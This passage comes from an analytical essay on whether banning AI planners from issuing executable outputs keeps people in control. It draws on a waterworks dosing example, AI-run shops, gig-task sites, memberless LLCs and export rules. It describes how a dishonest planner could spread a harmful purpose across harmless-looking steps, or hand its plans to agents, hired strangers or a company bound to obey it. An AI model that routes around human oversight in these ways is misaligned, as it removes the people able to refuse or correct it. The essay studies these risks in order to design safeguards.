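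Tests of models without human users had suggested that they would help people more than they did in the trial. According to an account by one of the people who ran the trial, published by the research organisation METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that the results differ because experts write the questions in such tests, while novices may not know what to ask or recognise a bad answer. On one task, the models often gave participants incorrect information. People who used the models more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to show than to describe.

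The trial doesn't quite test the objection to the output ban, because participants were given goals, not a finished procedure, and had to get instructions from the models themselves. A participant could fail because she asked the wrong question, the model answered badly, or she couldn't carry out a correct answer. Under the ban, a planner could still give her a complete and correct manual, and she would then fail only if she couldn't carry it out.

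The study also used mid-2025 models, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before it ended. Later models probably make fewer mistakes and may get better at drawing out what a novice needs to know, so 5.2% shouldn't count as a lasting limit. Tacit skill will probably improve more slowly than the models, because it depends on the person's practice. Even so, novices learned more from the tasks than a strict reading of Collins would suggest. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill.

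AI help has a much larger effect on work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

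That last result is a problem for defenders of the ban. The ban keeps a person involved for her judgement, but if her changes usually make the result worse, her employer will ask her to stop making them. Her judgement could still be valuable, because she might spoil some good answers but also catch a rare disastrous one. An employer who looks only at average scores won't see that value and will remove the check.

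Skill affects whether people will carry out instructions as well as whether they can. An experienced waterworks engineer can follow a complicated manual much better than a new recruit, but she is also more likely to notice that a dose is ten times too large. If this holds in general, the people most able to carry out a dangerous plan are also the best placed to refuse it, which favours the ban. This advantage depends on the engineer keeping her judgement. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI when examining patients seemed to become worse at making diagnoses without it. Similarly, an engineer who stopped choosing doses but kept taking samples and opening valves might lose the ability to spot a bad dose while still being highly skilled at delivering it.

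### When an AI chooses the experiments

Some research projects already come close to the arrangement that worries critics of the ban. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse described a system called Robin, which proposed hypotheses and experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. Robin therefore did most of what scientists usually regard as the thinking. It also used the results to make its next proposals, so the project is a case of repeated consultation.

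OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) credits GPT-5 with improvements that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This is good evidence that an AI can write instructions that skilled people can carry out and that work. It fits the results from novices, because trained scientists have the tacit skill that a written procedure leaves out.

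Success of this kind doesn't show how much discretion people used. A 79-fold improvement could come from a laboratory that carried out every proposal exactly as written, or from one whose scientists threw out the silly proposals, fixed a few others and chose which results to report back. To tell these cases apart, a laboratory could keep every original proposal and record what the scientists did with it and why. The record should separate changes of convenience, such as a different brand of container, from changes to the purpose or design of an experiment.

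A project like this also has protections that a dosing plan may lack. Its scientists know the field, they can repeat an experiment, and a bad proposal usually wastes a week without harming anyone outside the building. If they rarely override the AI, that may be because refusing would gain them little. Their compliance therefore doesn't show that they would follow an AI's plan for a reservoir as readily.

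### Trials that would settle the question

The experiments on wrong advice give people answers instead of procedures, and the laboratory trial gives them goals instead of instructions. A better test would combine their methods by giving people the same plan in versions that leave them different amounts of discretion, planting a fault in some copies, and counting how many people catch it.

A large tank could stand in for the reservoir, with three groups each given a different version of one plan. The first group would get advice on how to keep the water clear and would choose their own doses. The second would get a table of doses with the reason for each and the expected result. The third would get only the doses. Everyone would have the same training, instruments and right to stop. Some tables, and some of the advice, would recommend a dose that does visible harm.

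Each participant should encounter only one faulty step, well into the work, because a planner worth using would usually be right. If the chatbot were wrong half the time, the experiment would measure how people treat an adviser they have good reason to distrust. The researchers would also need to count how often people reject sound steps, because a group that refused half of all steps would catch many faults but could not run a waterworks.

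Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose 20% of people given a bare table catch the fault, and 40% of those given reasons do. By the standard calculation, a trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 20% to 30%, would take about 290 in each group.

In a trial, the type of fault matters as much as the number of people. A misplaced decimal point in a dose is visible on the page, so it tests whether people read carefully. To catch a dose that looks normal but kills fish, they have to watch the water and trust what they see over the manual. A harmful purpose spread over twenty ordinary steps is even harder to catch, and it worries critics most. A trial that used only misprints could make the human step look much safer than it is.

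Researchers could measure skill separately from obedience by adding a comparison to a trial like that of Hong and colleagues. Some novices would receive only the goal, others a complete procedure that experts had tested, and others the same procedure and an AI to consult. If the complete procedure raised success from around 5% to 60%, the main obstacle would have been getting good instructions, and a planner that writes them could enable almost anyone to carry out the task. If success stayed near 5%, a lack of tacit skill would be a barrier, at least until the novices had practised.

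The two sides predict different results from the tank trial. If people given a table of doses without explanations catch as many faults as people given only advice, detail doesn't make people follow instructions mechanically, and the ban can safely allow long procedures. If people catch steadily fewer faults as the plan leaves less open, the critics are right about detail, and the size of the drop would show how much discretion a safe procedure has to leave. If adding explanations alone restores most of the catches, a planner could still specify every dose, as long as it also told the staff what each dose was for and what they should see the next morning.

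## When an organization follows the planner

The tank trial would test people one at a time, but in a real town an organization, the waterworks, would follow the manual. An organization can carry out a plan that each of its members would have refused to carry out alone. But it also employs, or has to answer to, people whose job is to object. Researchers, journalists and courts have described several workplaces where software directs the workers, and these cases give some idea of how the two effects compare.

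### A plan that nobody has to approve

Suppose the council adopts the planner's manual and the waterworks divides it among four offices.

| Office | Its part of the manual | What it has no reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Order 300 kg of algicide every June | When the crew will use it |
| Dam maintenance | Drain half the water every July to inspect the wall | What goes into the rest |
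| Laboratory | Count the algae on Mondays and report "low" or "high" | What follows a "high" |
| Dosing crew | After a "high", add 300 kg | How much water there is |

If the full reservoir holds a million cubic metres, 300 kg of algicide comes to 0.3 milligrams per litre. In July it comes to 0.6. Suppose trout survive the lower concentration and die at the higher one. Each office follows its own page of the manual, and the fish die without anyone having to approve killing them. A single operator with the whole manual would have a fair chance of noticing the conflict. The four offices would behave the same way whether an honest planner wrote the plan by mistake or a dishonest one wrote it on purpose.

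Refusals also count for less if a manager can pass the job to someone else. Suppose each employee has a 40% chance of refusing a dubious step, independently of the others. A lone operator would block the step 40% of the time. A manager who can ask five employees in turn fails only if all five refuse:

0.4^5 ≈ 1%

The same five people would be a strong safeguard if every one of them had to sign before the step went ahead. It would then pass only if nobody refused:

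0.6^5 ≈ 8%

A larger staff can make a harmful step quite unlikely if one refusal is enough to stop it, or almost certain if it isn't. Real refusals aren't independent. An employee who refuses will often tell her colleagues why, which makes the next refusal more likely, but a manager who replaces her will probably look for someone more agreeable.

Employees also have a personal reason to treat a written procedure as binding. An operator who loses fish can defend herself more easily if she followed the manual than if she departed from it. Even someone who distrusts the planner may therefore decide that following it is safer for her career.

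The manual can outlast everyone who read it critically. If 15% of the staff leave each year, about 20% of the original staff remain after ten years (0.85^10). Suppose the council adopts the manual in year one, after an engineer explains that the highest dose is acceptable because nobody swims in the reservoir. The engineer retires in year four. In year six the council opens a bathing beach. The recreation office has never seen the manual, and the crew's table has no column for swimmers, so the crew adds the highest dose in a hot week in August. The people working there in year six are following town policy without having decided to trust the planner, and some of them may not know that an AI wrote the policy.

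### People whose job is to object

Organizations rarely follow instructions this closely. Unions sometimes put pressure on an employer without striking by working to rule, which means doing exactly what the written procedures require and nothing more. This disrupts work because staff normally depart from the procedures to get things done. A manual that the council adopts as policy might therefore affect the water less than its wording suggests.

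The waterworks also has to deal with people it can't replace. A lawyer will ask who pays if a bather falls ill. The union may refuse night sampling, and a supplier that lost the algicide contract has a motive to look for faults in the plan. A regulator can forbid a dose outright. Their objections work like the second calculation because the waterworks can't choose more agreeable people to make them.

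How useful auditors are depends on what they see and when. They usually work from last year's paperwork, after the dose has already gone into the water. They may also make the problem worse, because they often check whether staff followed the procedure. If the dosing crew skipped a dose after noticing the swimmers, such an audit would record the crew's good judgement as a failure. To help, auditors would have to assess whether the procedure still makes sense, which is a different job and requires more knowledge of reservoirs.

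### Drivers and warehouse workers

Software that schedules, monitors or rates employees is already common. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, published in 2025, 90% of US firms used at least one such tool, as did an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The figures include mild cases, such as programs that draw up shifts, so they are a poor measure of how many people take orders from software.

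Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore was a stronger case. Documents from the company's lawyers, which The Verge published in 2019, describe a system that tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. The warehouse dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. For the argument about planners, the number of overrides would be more informative than the number of dismissals, because supervisors' actual control over the warehouse depended on how often they reversed the system's decisions.

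In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged a similar claim about human review. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and maintained that employees took part in those decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic.

The output ban would forbid software like this because it issues orders directly. These cases still matter because both companies could point to a person between the software and its effects, the safeguard the ban is supposed to guarantee.

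### Shops run by a language model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the language model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude managed the stock, set the prices and was supposed to avoid bankruptcy, while people did the physical work. Anthropic worked on the project with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents.

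In this office, at least, the staff influenced the AI more than it influenced them. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money and that mischievous employees goaded Claude into selling them goods, particularly tungsten cubes, well below cost. For the second phase, the company added another AI agent as chief executive. According to The Decoder, discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the overall results were mixed.

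Andon Labs went much further in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent built on Claude models. The lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and provided $100,000 and a corporate card. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. People signed the lease and helped with permits. *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (SFist, 2026) adds that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and called in an employee at the last minute.

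In August 2026 the lab announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but the lab made a good part of that decision itself. Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it, and for months it issued warnings and arranged training. The lab then told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the employee was a good fit. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and it recommended parting ways only after the lab asked it to think harder. Humans at the lab reviewed that second recommendation and carried it out.

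Daily work in the shop doesn't sound like obedience to a machine either. One employee told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". In July an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

Staff at the shop probably face less pressure than a planner could put on workers elsewhere. Andon Labs employs them itself and guarantees their pay. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab, which has said it would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. An employee who refused an order from Luna could therefore appeal to the lab, but a waterworks employee might have no one to appeal to if the managers had adopted the planner's manual. The founders' long-term aims also leave less room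 for people than the present experiment does. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes co-founder Lukas Petersson describing a vision to "automate everything, every part of the organization".

A café in Stockholm follows the same pattern. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes an agent called Mona with a lease, a budget and full operational authority. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). In both businesses the software relies on people for physical tasks, and the lab could run a shop without the software. A town that had let its own engineers go would find it harder to overrule its planner.

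### Hiring strangers by the task

A planner's owner may not need a permanent staff. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets software agents advertise paid tasks, called bounties, to people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 bounties about two weeks after the launch for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Of these, 99 were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. People can also post through such connections, so this doesn't show that an AI acted alone. The median price was $25 per worker.

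One set of listings was for workers to phone a particular organization, a public library in one case, and send the answers in a fixed format to a web address. Mehta and Deshkumar infer that a program read the answers without human review. If they are right, the workers were the program's sensors, much as the operator is the planner's when she reports algae counts and waits for the next dose.

Strangers hired by the task are the most extreme case of the divided waterworks. Each sees only one job description, they don't know one another, and if one refuses, the requester can offer the same $25 to someone else. They may not even know whether a person or a program is hiring them. In the site's data, 300 of the 303 bounties were labeled "human", including every one that arrived through a software connection. The output ban would stop a planner from posting listings, but a clerk could divide the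 planner's manual into twenty tasks and post them in an afternoon. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that screening on such sites would have to consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. That is hard, particularly if the requester spreads the steps over several sites.

A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), gives a better picture of what requesters want. It examined 779 task listings from 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Nearly half (48.5%) required action in the physical world, 37.1% asked for a photograph as proof, and 19.4% asked for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. The site's data linked 72 listings to an agent or bot. Of these, 75.0% required physical action, compared with 44.7% of listings labeled as human. This fits the idea that software hires people mainly for physical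 work, but the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the differences as a hypothesis.

Both studies counted advertisements, which don't show whether anyone took the job. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings by the time YeckehZaare collected them, and two competing sites were almost empty. The argument about executors depends on how many workers read a task, thought it looked wrong and left it alone, but the records don't include that number.

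### A company that must obey

The council that adopted the reservoir manual could repeal it next year. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that a company can tie itself to a system's outputs much more tightly. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a US form of business whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2021) regards the rise of entities governed only or mainly by such an agreement as a radical and largely unnoticed change in the law.

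In this technique, a person forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a named software system determines. She transfers money or property to the company and then resigns as its only member. If the company survives her resignation, the software controls an entity that can own land and sign contracts. Bayern (2016) describes such companies as legal persons "whose actions are determined solely by agreement or algorithm".

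An operating agreement can get around the output ban because it is an ordinary document. Suppose the town transfers its reservoir to an LLC whose agreement requires it to apply the dose given in the planner's latest report. The agreement and the reports are all prose, so the planner has produced no executable artifact. Yet a manager who chose a different dose would be breaking the company's own rules. The planner could even have drafted the agreement, since a contract is a kind of written procedure.

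Such a company might not last, because the uniform act on which many states base their LLC law dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Häusermann notes in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response from the standpoint of Swiss law, that Bayern's claim covers only certain states. But the company could instead keep a member who has no real power. Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands of members who may act only unanimously. In practice the difference seems small. He adds that a company formed where the law permits this can probably operate elsewhere, so one permissive jurisdiction could be enough.

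Others expect judges to find a way to block the arrangement, because it is too far outside legal experience or because the law exists to protect human beings. Bayern rejects this objection in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). In an interview with his publisher, Cambridge University Press (2021), he granted that everything in law is open to dispute but said that new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming would serve almost as safe harbours for his technique. Until a court rules on such a company, both sides can only guess what judges will do.

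A more important limit for the reservoir is that an operating agreement binds only the company. The company still needs a supplier for the algicide, a bank, and someone to open the valve, and any of them can refuse. A regulator can also order it to stop dosing, regardless of what the agreement requires. Bayern's technique strengthens the planner's control over the company by removing the person at the top who could change course, but the company still needs the cooperation of people who never signed the agreement to control the water.

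### When a court treats advice as a decision

A supplier of planners might argue that its product only advises and that the client decides. SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores in C-634/21. EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the scores as such decisions. The Court's test was whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

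The judges were partly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, a rejected applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The same gap could arise in a town if the waterworks said that it followed the planner and the planner's supplier said that it only gave advice.

On this reasoning, whether an output is advice depends on what the client does with it. The same dosing report could be advice to a town whose engineers question it and a decision for a town that applies it every Monday. The output ban sorts outputs by form, so it treats both cases the same. The planner's supplier can't distinguish them either unless it follows what happens after delivery.

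The ruling covers only decisions about individuals. In a reservoir plan, that would include a recommendation to dismiss an operator, but not most of the plan, such as a dose of algicide. The law also allows automated decisions, subject to safeguards, if a contract makes them necessary, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The Court didn't define "strongly" as a percentage, so a bank that overrules one score in ten can't be sure whether the ruling applies to it.

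In February 2025 the Court added a requirement about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The same standard would be sensible for a planner's dosing rules.

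### Counting departures

None of these cases includes evidence of how often an organization departs from the software's recommendations. A waterworks could keep the same kind of log as a laboratory that tests an AI's proposals, and add who approved each change. The log would have to include answers that people sent back. At Andon Market, the lab passed over a formal warning before following Luna's final recommendation exactly, so a log of only final recommendations would show full compliance.

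A crew might also rarely depart from the planner's instructions because the planner is usually right, so the waterworks would have to plant errors to find out, as in the tank trial. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing whether people detect a planted error and how the quality of their supervision changes with tiredness and the number of tasks they oversee. A waterworks could occasionally slip a wrong dose into the instructions, with a supervisor ready to step in before the valve opens. If the crew followed all 30 wrong doses in a test, it would probably catch fewer than 10% of such errors in the long run, because a crew that caught 10% would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

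The tests should run for years and include new recruits, since critics expect the manual to gain authority as its first readers leave. If staff in year six catch as many planted errors as staff did in year one, the critics are wrong on this point, at least for this waterworks. If they catch far fewer, the council should require a fresh review of the manual every few years by people who are free to reject it.

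The record also needs to name everyone who can stop the plan and state whether each person sees the whole manual, can halt the dosing without asking anyone, and can be replaced by their manager for doing so. These answers may be wrong, so the waterworks should hold drills. For example, the council could ask the laboratory assistant to stop the dosing on an ordinary Monday and time how long the valve takes to close.

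## When later software and machines can run text and designs

All of these checks assume that people open the valve. Suppose that in year three the waterworks fits motors to its valves, connects them to a computer, and tells a language-model agent to follow the planner's manual. Such an agent uses a language model to read text and choose each step, and other software to carry it out. The manual passed the output ban in year one because it was a procedure for the staff, but the agent can now follow the same unchanged text to dose the reservoir without them.

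### Text and its interpreter

For programmers, whether a text is executable depends on what receives it. A Python program is a text file. A word processor displays the text, while a program called an interpreter carries out its instructions. A computer without the interpreter can store the file but can't run it. A language-model agent is an interpreter for ordinary prose, as long as the prose concerns things the agent can reach. An agent with no connection to the pumps described in a dosing manual can summarise the manual but can't carry out its instructions.

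The output ban forbids whatever needs no further human decision, so one way to make the idea exact is to count decisions. Write h(x, I) for the number of decisions that people must still make before text x takes effect, once interpreter I has received it. For dosing software in a pump controller, h is 0. The same controller can't use the written manual at all, so in that case h is infinite. If T is the set of interpreters that exist, then x is executable when

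min over I in T of h(x, I) = 0

A new tool can lower this minimum but can't raise it. Progress in software can therefore make permitted outputs forbidden, but forbidden outputs can become permitted only if someone takes a tool out of use.

A machine can also use texts far too long for people. In their 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a mind could work by following rules instead of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky thought rules good enough for a complicated world would be too numerous for anyone except "some nonhuman mind with a large enough and perfect enough memory". The manual listing every possible summer had about 3.5 billion lines. At 60 characters a line, that is roughly 210 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a simple program could find the right line in a moment. A manual covering ten summers would still need more lines than any machine could store.

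An agent doesn't need such a list because it can fill the gaps in a plan itself. Leaving choices open is a safeguard when trusted staff carry out the plan, but an agent would make those choices itself. Loose advice is therefore the safest output to give a person but may be the riskiest to give an agent that can act on it. For example, an engineer can fully test a table of 27 doses, which leaves an agent hardly more freedom than the banned software would have. Nobody can test "use algicide when needed" in the same way.

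*When the Machine Starts to Act*, a computer scientist's account of their own research paper, gives four questions for deciding when an AI's output has become an act: whether the system can change something outside itself, whether it chooses the means or only follows a precise instruction, whether the results would be hard to undo, and whether they matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust. An agent given loose advice chooses more of the means than one given a complete table, so it is closer to acting by the second question. The banned dosing controller only applies fixed rules, so it might not count as acting by that question.

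### Plain-language files that agents follow

The same computer scientist describes trying two agents on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep mistakes from affecting the real one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had almost full access to its virtual machine, where it drafted a spreadsheet from scratch and built an interactive website. OpenClaw diagnosed driver faults that were slowing the computer, adjusted system settings and searched for cheap flights to Bangladesh. The scientist found it convenient to hand over each task, but worried about losing the pause between deciding and doing, when people ask whether they should act at all.

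Developers also leave instructions for agents in text files. In AGENTS.md, a format that OpenAI and other companies promoted in 2025, a software project's owners explain how to build and test the project and which conventions to follow. Coding agents read the file before they start work. Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in October 2025, are folders that hold a written procedure and sometimes scripts. The agent first sees a short description of each skill, then loads the full procedure when a task seems to call for it. Someone could put the planner's manual in such a folder unchanged, though people still decide which files an agent may load, and Anthropic advises them to use skills only from sources they trust.

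Coding agents can also build software from written specifications. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, released Spec Kit in September 2025. A developer describes what a program should do and why, and a coding agent turns this into a specification, a technical plan, a list of tasks and finally the code. Kiro, a programming tool that Amazon introduced the same year, works through a similar series of documents. In both, the developer is supposed to review each document before the agent continues.

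Under the output ban, the planner may describe a dosing controller in any amount of detail, provided it doesn't write the code. The waterworks could then use tools like these to turn the description into code, with its staff giving only a few approvals. Those approvals could be valuable if an engineer reads the documents closely. But the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted most of the wrong answers they read, and a long specification is harder to check than a puzzle about a bat and a ball.

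### How long an agent can work from a written brief

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do alone. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November.

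METR's updated time horizon chart adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. On the original chart, the horizon doubled every four months. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but can't easily do so when success is vague or slow to appear.

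Other writers doubt that the chart describes real work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer has to mark them. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which agents manage much shorter tasks than the tests suggest. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

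Even on the tests, equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

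These limits protect the town less than they seem to, because a good manual divides a vague ten-year job into well-defined weekly tasks, the kind agents do best. At twenty doses each summer, the plan contains 200 doses, and each might take a person an hour. The agent can start afresh every Monday with the manual and last week's log. An agent that would lose track of a month-long project could still keep a ten-year plan going, because the planner did the long-range thinking when it wrote the manual.

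Reliability is a bigger obstacle. If the agent gets each dose right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any one mistake ruins the plan, the chance of getting all 200 doses right over ten years is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% it is about 82%. These figures are too low for a real reservoir, where staff could correct most wrong doses, but they are a reason for the town to keep someone watching. A small improvement in a later agent could also make the same manual much more likely to work.

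### Firearm files that are ready for a machine

US export law already has to separate designs that a machine can build from designs that it can't. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, generally don't apply to published information, such as library books, conference talks and public websites. As of August 2026, paragraph (c) of *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), makes an exception for firearms. A file for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, stays controlled if someone posts it online and it is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment.

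BIS added this exception after public objections. In 2018 it had proposed to treat online firearm files like other published information, and many people objected that the government would have no oversight of who made or used the guns. BIS explained the change in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). It argued that a machine-ready file is "functional in nature" because it can cause a machine to make a gun from physical materials. BIS held that restricting such files doesn't violate the right to free speech, and it didn't restrict books and magazines.

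BIS was concerned with how easily the files could spread online without a trace, as well as with what they could do, so its rule doesn't stop Americans from handing or mailing them to each other within the United States. A court order delayed the change for more than a year. The new control took effect on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register's 2021 notice of the same title. Until then, the State Department's arms export rules had covered the files.

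Engineers usually draw an object in a computer-aided design (CAD) file, which describes the object's shape, and other software turns the shape into instructions for a particular machine. BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) explain that a CAD file also counts as "ready for insertion" if software can convert it with "no or minimal" further information or handling from the operator. In the notation above, BIS treats a file as executable when h is 0 or close to it. Anyone unsure about a file can ask BIS to classify it.

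| What someone shares | Does the sender need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| A book on gun-making in a public library | No |
| Drawings on a public website that an engineer must rework for a machine | No, because they count as published |
| A CAD file on a public website that software can convert almost unaided | Yes |
| A file of machine instructions on a public website | Yes |
| An unpublished CAD design sent to a factory in Germany | Yes |

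The drawings and the CAD file on the public websites may describe the same part equally accurately. They differ only in how much work they leave for the operator, which depends on the conversion software as well as the file. If better software makes the engineer's work unnecessary, the rule could cover the drawings even though neither has changed. BIS expected the machines to change too. It acknowledged that 3D-printed firearms had technical limitations in 2020, but called the ability to make commercially viable ones inevitable.

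The same is true of a planner's design for a dosing station. The output ban permits drawings of a pump housing but forbids the file for the machine that makes it, although a workshop might be able to turn the drawings into that file very quickly. A developer could copy BIS and forbid any design that software can convert almost unaided. That would be better than listing file formats, but the developer would have to keep checking what the software can do.

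The same progress might invalidate BIS's free-speech argument, which depends on a fairly clear difference between files that make a machine do something and texts that inform a reader. If software could work directly from a library book, the book would be functional in BIS's sense, and a court would probably be much less willing to let the government restrict it. Lawmakers would then have to allow some executable text, or control the machines and materials instead.

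Unlike the output ban, the export regulations that BIS enforces also forbid acting with intent to evade them, so investigators can pursue conduct that no definition of a file would cover. They can question people and demand records, and a conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. A developer can't easily tell whether a planner meant its manual for the staff or for a later agent, so a rule for planners has to rely more on the text itself.

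### The outer shell command

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky described a planner for hypothetical problems as "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing". A shell is a program for typing commands to a computer, and a one-line command can send one program's output straight into another.

The output ban was a fairly good defence while that line could only run programs. Now the line can pass forty pages of advice on grass strips to an agent, which can write to the farmers, draft contracts and order the seed. The agent may do these things badly, and farmers can refuse to sign. But the ban no longer guarantees that a person will be needed to put the advice into action.

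Ngo argued that planning and acting can be very different when the planner may give only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could build a perfectly safe program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" and asked what made a short plan so hard to find that people hadn't already thought of it. A short plan gives a hostile planner less room to hide something harmful in the details. But if an agent carries out the plan, the agent supplies those details, so brevity helps only if the town has more reason to trust the agent than the planner.

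Defenders of the ban can answer that somebody has to add the command. That person makes a separate decision, and a government can forbid it, require a licence for it or make the person pay for the damage. The firearm rule works this way, since BIS regulates posting a file and leaves Americans free to draw one. *When the Machine Starts to Act* similarly includes whoever connected the tool among the people who might have to answer for an agent's mistakes.

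This answer works well for the reservoir, where the valves have one owner, an inspector can see what controls them, and a rule that no agent may operate them without a person present would be easy to check. It works less well for a plan carried out through emails, payments and hired strangers, because anyone with a copy and access to an agent can start it in private, and a regulator may learn of it only from the results. Companies also face commercial pressure to sell planners with the tools already connected, so the decision may stop being separate.

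The barrier is very easy to remove, and how much that matters depends on who can remove it. A developer can watch for the command if the planner's answers stay inside one laboratory, but if the answers go to millions of customers, the developer has to trust every customer not to give that command.

### Judging an output by the tools of its time

The most direct repair is to ban the planner from outputting any text that a tool available at the time could carry out without a person. Developers could test each answer by giving it to the best available agent in a simulated waterworks. They would also have to run the agent without the answer, since it might do well unaided. Suppose the agent keeps the water clear in 30 of 100 simulated summers on its own, in 45 with the planner's advice, and in 85 with the full manual. The advice has added 15 clear summers and the manual 55, and a rule could set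 a limit somewhere between them.

An answer that helps a person run a waterworks will usually help an AI agent as well. A limit strict enough to make an operating manual useless to agents would remove much of what makes it useful to the staff. Some instructions help only people. For example, an agent without a suitable sensor cannot follow an instruction to stop dosing if the water smells of rotten eggs. Software also cannot carry out instructions that require manual skill, at least until someone builds a capable enough robot.

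The limit would also need frequent revision. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, a 16-hour horizon would become 128 hours, or about three working weeks, within a year. Fithian's and Naam's results are good reasons not to take that projection literally, but even a much slower trend would make the limit outdated before a ten-year plan ended. Each revision forced by a new tool would make the ban stricter.

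This definition becomes unworkable as agents improve. An agent good enough to act well on bare advice would make advice executable, so the ban would have to cover advice too. A still better agent could act on the town's original request to keep the reservoir free of algae for ten years, which would make the request an executable text that the town had written itself. By then, restricting the planner would achieve little, because the agent could plan and act without it.

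Outputs from before a revision are also a problem. BIS faced this with firearm files that people had already posted, and decided that the controls apply no matter when someone posted a file or how often others have downloaded it. Anyone who wants to post the file again needs a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Such a rule can deter people from spreading a file further, but it can't recall the copies they already have.

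The ban's effect on a planner's manuals depends on whether they are judged by the tools that exist when the planner writes them or when someone uses them. If the date of writing counts, a manual stays permitted even after an agent learns to run it. If the date of use counts, no developer can know in advance whether an output complies. It would be fairer to make the developer responsible for the tools that exist when the planner writes a manual, and the waterworks responsible for any agent it later gives the manual to.

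The council could also approve the manual for use by people only, and set a date after which engineers must retest it with the newest agents. This would cost little, and it would catch the case where a well-meaning manager automates the dosing without asking anyone. It would not affect copies outside the waterworks, and if the manual is public, as council documents often are, the town can't know how many copies exist.

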